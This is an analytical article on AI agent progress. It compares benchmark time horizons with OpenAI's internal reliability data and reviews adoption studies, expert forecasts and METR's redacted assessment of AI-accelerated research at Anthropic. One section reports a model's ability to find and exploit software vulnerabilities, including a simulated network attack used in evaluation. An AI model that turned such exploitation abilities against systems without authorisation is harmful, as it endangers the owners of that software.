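| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Benchmarks, for the best model on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

*AI 2027* is a widely read forecast from 2025 in which AI soon takes over AI research. The top row is the fairest comparison, because it uses the same model on both sides. The bottom row compares the most capable model available with the ones that OpenAI's and Google's staff were using, and this alone makes the gap about four times as wide.

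Naam attributes the gap to testing agents on neat tasks that a program can grade, a weakness that METR acknowledges. The dispute is over how large the gap is and whether it is growing.

The benchmark side of the ratio is partly an estimate, because METR's older chart could not measure models this strong. Naam instead estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale of many benchmarks, and got a little over six hours for the same model. Any error in converting index scores into horizons also distorts the ratio. The 80% horizons were already the least reliable part of METR's results. Moss had argued that they were about ten times too long, which would account for most of a thirty-threefold gap. Barry's alternative curves would have made the gap up to twice as wide.

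The tasks differ as well. METR's human times came from professionals who were new to each project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a one-hour task in those estimates is harder than a one-hour task on METR's scale. Real requests can also be vague or, as with Answer.AI's request to Devin about Railway, impossible. Benchmark designers remove impossible tasks, but a researcher may not know a task is impossible until somebody has tried it.

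Even a small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens an agent's 80% time horizon. The table assumes an agent that has a 50% horizon of three hours on feasible tasks and whose odds of success halve whenever task length doubles (β = 1 in METR's formula). It then adds the same share of impossible tasks at every length.

| Impossible tasks | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 minutes | 3 hours |
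| 10% | 23 minutes | 2 h 24 min |
| 15% | 11 minutes | 2 h 6 min |
| 20% | none | 1 h 48 min |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.80/0.85), and it can do that only on very short tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, shrinks to a quarter of its length, while its 50% horizon shrinks by less than a third. If 20% of tasks are impossible, the agent would have to succeed on all the others to reach 80%, which it can't do at any task length.

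On the curve that METR fitted to GPT-5, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would complete about a third of tasks lasting nearly three hours. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. Their success fell more slowly with task length than on METR's tasks, which suggests that many of their failures on short tasks had little to do with length. Impossible requests would explain those failures, but so would vague requests or careless agents, and the agent is blameless only if the request was impossible. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many failures had each cause. If 15% of the requests were impossible, Naam's thirty-threefold gap would shrink to about eightfold, which would still be large.

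Naam added a response to three objections: that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of the others, and that some tasks were impossible. He complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. The company also redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). His complaint is fair, and without this information outsiders can't confirm or rule out that Anthropic's models are far ahead. His article also includes an appendix on how much the uncertainties in general matter.

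Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The change in what staff delegated might explain the slower growth, and four months is a short time to measure a trend. Impossible tasks can't explain it, because a constant share of them lowers the horizon without slowing its growth.

Results on the longer tasks suggest the opposite. The success rate rose from 23% to 46%, which nearly triples the odds of success, from 0.30 to 0.85. With β = 1, the 50% horizon would also have nearly tripled since March. METR's horizon doubled every four and a half months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, and at that rate it would grow by about as much in seven months. The same company's records may therefore show success on hard tasks rising at roughly the benchmark pace while dependable success on easy ones lags, which would let both sides cite real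 data. Rabanser and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared average accuracy with reliability.

Naam's evidence is strongest against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can take over unsupervised. An employer who needs 80% reliability on whatever staff request should expect a horizon much closer to OpenAI's 12 minutes than to six hours. The evidence is weaker on the exact size of the gap, and weaker still on whether progress has slowed.

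### Adoption and results

Even OpenAI's own staff were slow to adopt agents at first. The company's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that for the first few months after Codex's release, staff still used the chatbot ChatGPT as their default tool. In September 2026, Fortune reported that a few people at OpenAI were comfortable running many agents, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly. These employees had free access, expert colleagues and encouragement to use agents, so cost and ignorance of the product can't explain their hesitation.

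Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomised trial that began in March 2026 with social scientists who did not yet use coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them two months of Claude Code and followed them, along with a control group, for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted agents on their own. They produced more research than those who had not, and an automated grader scored their work higher. But productive researchers may be quicker to try new tools, so the randomised result deserves more weight.

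Offering people Claude Code changed their habits less than one might expect. In the group with access, 42% used AI to analyze data, compared with 35% of the control group, and 34% used it to clean data, compared with 25%. An average over the whole group can hide a larger effect on the minority who changed how they worked. Six months is also a short time to finish a social science paper, so the extra projects may still lead to extra papers.

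Scientists may also be held up by the parts of their work that an agent doesn't speed up. If cleaning and analysing data take 30% of the time a paper needs, and an agent makes that part three times as fast, the total falls by only 20%. Even instant cleaning and analysis would save only 30%. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that scientists' use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a few activities. They studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, and reading and writing made up over half of the average user's scientific requests. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to clarify, check or revise the answer. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but after METR's trial, such an expectation is weak evidence that it will.

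Adoption still rose quickly. Regular use of coding agents doubled from 20% in March to 40% in October among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed. After the two free months, 31% of those in the trial started paying. Cognition's revenue grew by more than half between September and December, but Gartner found that only 17% of organisations had deployed agents, and it still expects many projects to be cancelled. Heavy spending by a small share of firms could explain both the revenue growth and the low rate of deployment.

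Low adoption would be evidence of slow progress if people took up agents in proportion to how good they were. But people have reason to wait until delegating a task saves them time, and that can happen rather suddenly. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, the agent succeeds with probability p, and writing the instructions and checking the result takes c minutes. If a failed attempt is worthless, the expected time with the agent is

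c + (1 − p) × T

If an employee has to do the task by hand whenever the agent fails, using the agent saves time on average only when instructing and checking it takes less time than its success rate multiplied by the time the task takes by hand. For a three-hour task with an hour of instructions and checking, the agent's 23% success rate, which OpenAI recorded in March, would bring the average to 199 minutes, 19 more than doing the task by hand. At 46%, the average would be 157 minutes, a saving of 23. An employee who tried the agent in March was therefore right to give up on it, but that experience would no longer be a reliable guide by the autumn.

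Checking time matters as much as capability in this calculation. If checking took the employee an hour and a half instead of an hour, the agent would still waste time at a 46% success rate, and adoption would stay at zero even though the success rate had doubled. That may remain the case for years at a bank that must document every decision. Agents may have started saving time long ago for a programmer whose tests run in two minutes, which is one reason coding agents spread first.

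## How experts judge the pace of progress

People who follow agents closely disagree widely about how fast agents are improving, even though they have mostly seen the same benchmark scores and adoption figures. In November 2026, one group of forecasters expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027. Other experts have argued that dependable agents are a decade away, or that language models will never become dependable. Many of their predictions are now old enough to check.

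### Reasons to expect slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers behind the study of agent reliability, argue that capability, reliability and adoption move at different speeds. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI with electricity, which brought factory owners little gain for decades, until they reorganised their factories around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to take similarly long to reorganise work around AI, and to adopt it most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

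In their own tests, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which fits this argument. The evidence on adoption is mixed. Gartner found agents at only 17% of organisations, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) note in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion about nine months after its release. Programmers already used automated tests and reviewed each other's changes, so they had less to reorganise than a hospital would. Equally fast growth in medicine would be much harder to reconcile with the argument.

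Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks the main obstacle is in the models themselves. He argues that a language model learns which patterns occur in text without forming a dependable model of the world, so it fails unpredictably on cases unlike its training data. In January 2025, he predicted that companies would hype agents all year but agents would stay unreliable outside narrow uses. Answer.AI's month with Devin supports his prediction. But GPT-4 came out a year after his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and agents' time horizons then grew about 200-fold in three years.

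Marcus replies that much of the recent progress comes from connecting models to programs that follow exact rules, such as code interpreters, an approach he has recommended for decades. He is right that agents would do far worse without these programs, but a model's weakness limits an agent only if no tool can make up for it.

In December 2024, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet the AI skeptic Gary Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, a sensible bet only for someone more than 91% sure of winning.

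AI companies had been calling 2025 the year of agents. In his October 2025 interview, the source of the "march of nines", Andrej Karpathy said "decade of agents" was more accurate, because it would take about that long before an agent could do the job of an employee or an intern. He said agents could not keep learning on the job and were poor at using computers. He had just written nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot, almost entirely by hand because coding agents had been more trouble than help.

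Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. In February 2026, he wrote that they basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since. In March, he left an agent to improve nanochat's training for about two days. It found about twenty changes that together cut the time needed to train a small model by about 11%. The task suited an agent because a program could score every experiment. But his ten-year estimate was for an agent that could fill a whole job. In October 2026, Epoch AI would still have rejected or returned every piece of work its agents produced.

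### Reasons to expect fast change

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on the idea that once AI does a large share of AI research, better models will help produce still better ones sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

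FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the original scenario's timeline forecast, had expected the wait for superhuman programmers to be about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, judges models by giving them difficult work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says Anthropic's newest model is "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He calls the model jagged because it performs like an expert at much of this work but falls well below people at some important parts.

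Fable 5.2 turned a tiny keyboard into a games console on its first try and wrote six games for it, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for doing so. When he told it to launch a business, it compared 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to find building projects for equipment sellers. Mollick said he would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan. He stopped before the launch, so nobody knows whether the model could have run the business. The model estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success.

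Its weaknesses showed when Mollick asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

Mollick chose these examples himself and had early access to a model he admires. Even so, his account of its weaknesses fits Epoch AI's stricter test, in which Fable 5.2 failed to meet the standard for an employee's work. Mollick gave feedback and judged the repaired result, while Epoch judged what the model submitted without help. An agent that can fix its work but can't tell that it needs fixing will look much better when a person gives it feedback.

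### What surveys asked

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of the respondents, 79% thought that perceptions of AI's capabilities did not match reality. On a separate question, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

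The second answer soon became outdated because "current approaches" changed. Companies were already moving from making models larger to training them on long tasks with reinforcement learning. A respondent who expected larger models alone to fall short may have been right, even though agents improved rapidly. The first answer is hard to check because people can misjudge AI by expecting too little as well as too much. The report nevertheless discussed that answer mainly as evidence of hype.

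The Forecasting Research Institute collects numerical forecasts from a panel of more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people in the industry. In its first results, published in November 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. That is growth of roughly 28% a year, which is fast for most technologies but far slower than the growth in agents' time horizons. The experts may have expected adoption to lag behind capability, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

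AI Digest surveyed people for their predictions about 2025, so the answers can already be checked. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also predicted about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

Forecasters can also grade themselves, as the annual State of AI Report does. Of the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The report deserves credit for publishing its misses, but its 48% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each prediction seemed at the time, because safer predictions would have raised the rate.

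### Forecasts checked against outcomes

*AI 2027* described the agents of 2025 as "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable". The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) rates this description as broadly accurate, though coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than expected. The scenario's numerical predictions had mixed results.

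| *AI 2027*'s prediction | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| An AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American AI company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, the project judged that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, but almost half of them concern computing power, so that category would count for more than any other.

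Both the scenario and the AI Digest survey overestimated progress on SWE-bench and underestimated revenue. One would expect the opposite errors if capability always advanced faster than adoption, although a few heavy spenders could account for much of the revenue.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In early 2025, he thought agents might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%.

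Greenblatt then expected time horizons to double about every 170 days and reach two working weeks around the start of 2028, which implied one working week in July 2027. METR's new tests, which rely heavily on estimated human times, put the best models at about one working week in November 2026, eight months sooner. GPT-5 had earlier fallen short of what Greenblatt had thought possible, also by about eight months of progress at the early 2025 pace. A forecaster who updates on every new model can easily overcorrect, particularly when two or three releases determine whether a year's progress looks fast or slow.

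In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40, which is about one working week by METR's measure. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, she noted in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that it had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software engineering tasks at least once. Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

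### Was Claude Mythos Preview a leap?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Through a project called Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations to secure their own programs, and offered them up to $100 million in free use. Critics suspected exaggeration. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several security benchmarks and that its release had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June.

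Epoch examined finding a weakness and exploiting it as separate skills. Finding one might mean noticing a line of code that could let an outsider corrupt a computer's memory. Exploiting it means working out the exact input that crashes the program or gives the attacker control.

Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index to measure exploitation, then compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but the central estimate for Mythos Preview is more than twice that for GPT-5.5.

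Some of the critics' comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's members got a stronger version. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which hid the gap between the two models.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later tested the stronger version. The model completed an attack on a simulated network called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once. Compared with one other model that failed all ten of its attempts, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the result adds only a little to the benchmark evidence.

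It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding weaknesses. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 2.4 times as many serious vulnerabilities in April as in a typical month of 2025, and 3.6 times as many in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching. If organisations had spent as much on an older model, they might have found many of the same flaws. The security startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier when somebody has already picked out the code that contains it.

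Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and earlier AI scanners had already searched it, so even a much better model may have had little left to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. It had received free access through Glasswing, so its praise deserves some caution.

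Epoch concluded that the jump in exploitation was real but the practical gain in finding flaws was uncertain. Better exploitation still helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves people from investigating false alarms. Anthropic was therefore right about exploitation, and its claim about finding flaws was plausible but unproven, so those who suspected that the whole announcement was marketing were wrong.

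### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

The forecasts of a superhuman researcher depend on whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Early evidence came largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The problems included the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. Another survey had suggested that Mythos Preview made staff four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt asked what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

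In June, Anthropic said its next model, Mythos 5, was well below its human engineers at automating AI research and was on the expected trend. METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and also found it roughly on trend, but the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on what it could do.

METR then got much closer access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, up to the end of October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress in the nineteen months before.

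| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

According to AP's (2026) summary of the finding, Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, where agents have improved most.

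The main interval also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumptions about task difficulty, and reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR found that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, and at 1.1 times there would be hardly any acceleration. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more unusual than it was.

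In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. The newer, unreleased models kept to the faster pace, which makes a single lucky jump less likely.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this guess that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year.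 Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, and thought that others had ignored what the companies' staff were telling them.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Progress comes both from computing power and from better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and only methods sped up, then methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

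0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

speed of improvement in methods = √(labour × experimental computing power)

If experimental computing power stays the same, improving methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast. Cotra thinks this matches the tenfold estimate surprisingly well.

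The match is weak support. METR treated the emoji-reaction polls as very loose evidence, and developers in its 2025 trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The calculation also depends heavily on how much labour contributes to research output. If the share is two thirds instead of half, improving methods two to three times as fast would take only about three to five times as much labour, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

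Outsiders can't settle such questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up their work. The redactions covered estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

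Anthropic's earlier public statement makes the complaint more serious. In August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In its private report, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

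METR took no payment for the assessment and kept control of its conclusions, but it depends on the goodwill of AI companies for access and acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These disclosures make METR easier to trust but can't replace the missing evidence. The finding of faster progress on benchmarks is reasonably well supported, but the 80% attributed to AI is an informed guess that outsiders can't check.

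### Facts, definitions and extrapolation

Some of the disagreement is about facts that companies could publish. Anthropic's records might show how much of its acceleration came from AI and how much from hiring or a few good ideas. Data from other developers could explain why progress looks 1.9 times as fast at Anthropic but 1.4 times as fast across the field. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The first would mean that Anthropic had sped up less than it seems.

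Other disagreements are about definitions. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 almost an AGI under a definition that leaves out physical work and dealing with people. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, required models to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture might meet that standard in mathematics, but a model that doesn't notice that the website it made is dull falls short of it in other fields. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, a superhuman researcher has to do every part of an AI researcher's job, including the judgement that Mollick found lacking. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model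 could fully automate AI research.

Experts disagree most widely about extrapolation, because people who accept the same measurements can still expect different futures. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures for automation and productivity, so they are less independent than they look. Some leave out further gains from automation, which would tend to make their dates too late. Others would give dates that are too early if staff overstate how much AI helps them.

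Cotra thinks progress could also speed up because many year-long projects consist of smaller tasks. An agent that could reliably do two weeks of work might then complete much larger projects by dividing them among copies of itself. Cotra doubts this will work fully, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

Karpathy extrapolates from self-driving cars, and Narayanan and Kapoor from the electrification of factories. Those comparisons fit customers' use of agents better than they fit research inside an AI company, which can discard failed experiments and needs no regulator's approval to adopt its own tools. But experiments still need computing power, and the evidence Anthropic redacted includes details of that bottleneck. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training models, although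 researchers described "signs of life". The AI Futures Project's forecast requires AI to take over that work by the end of 2027.
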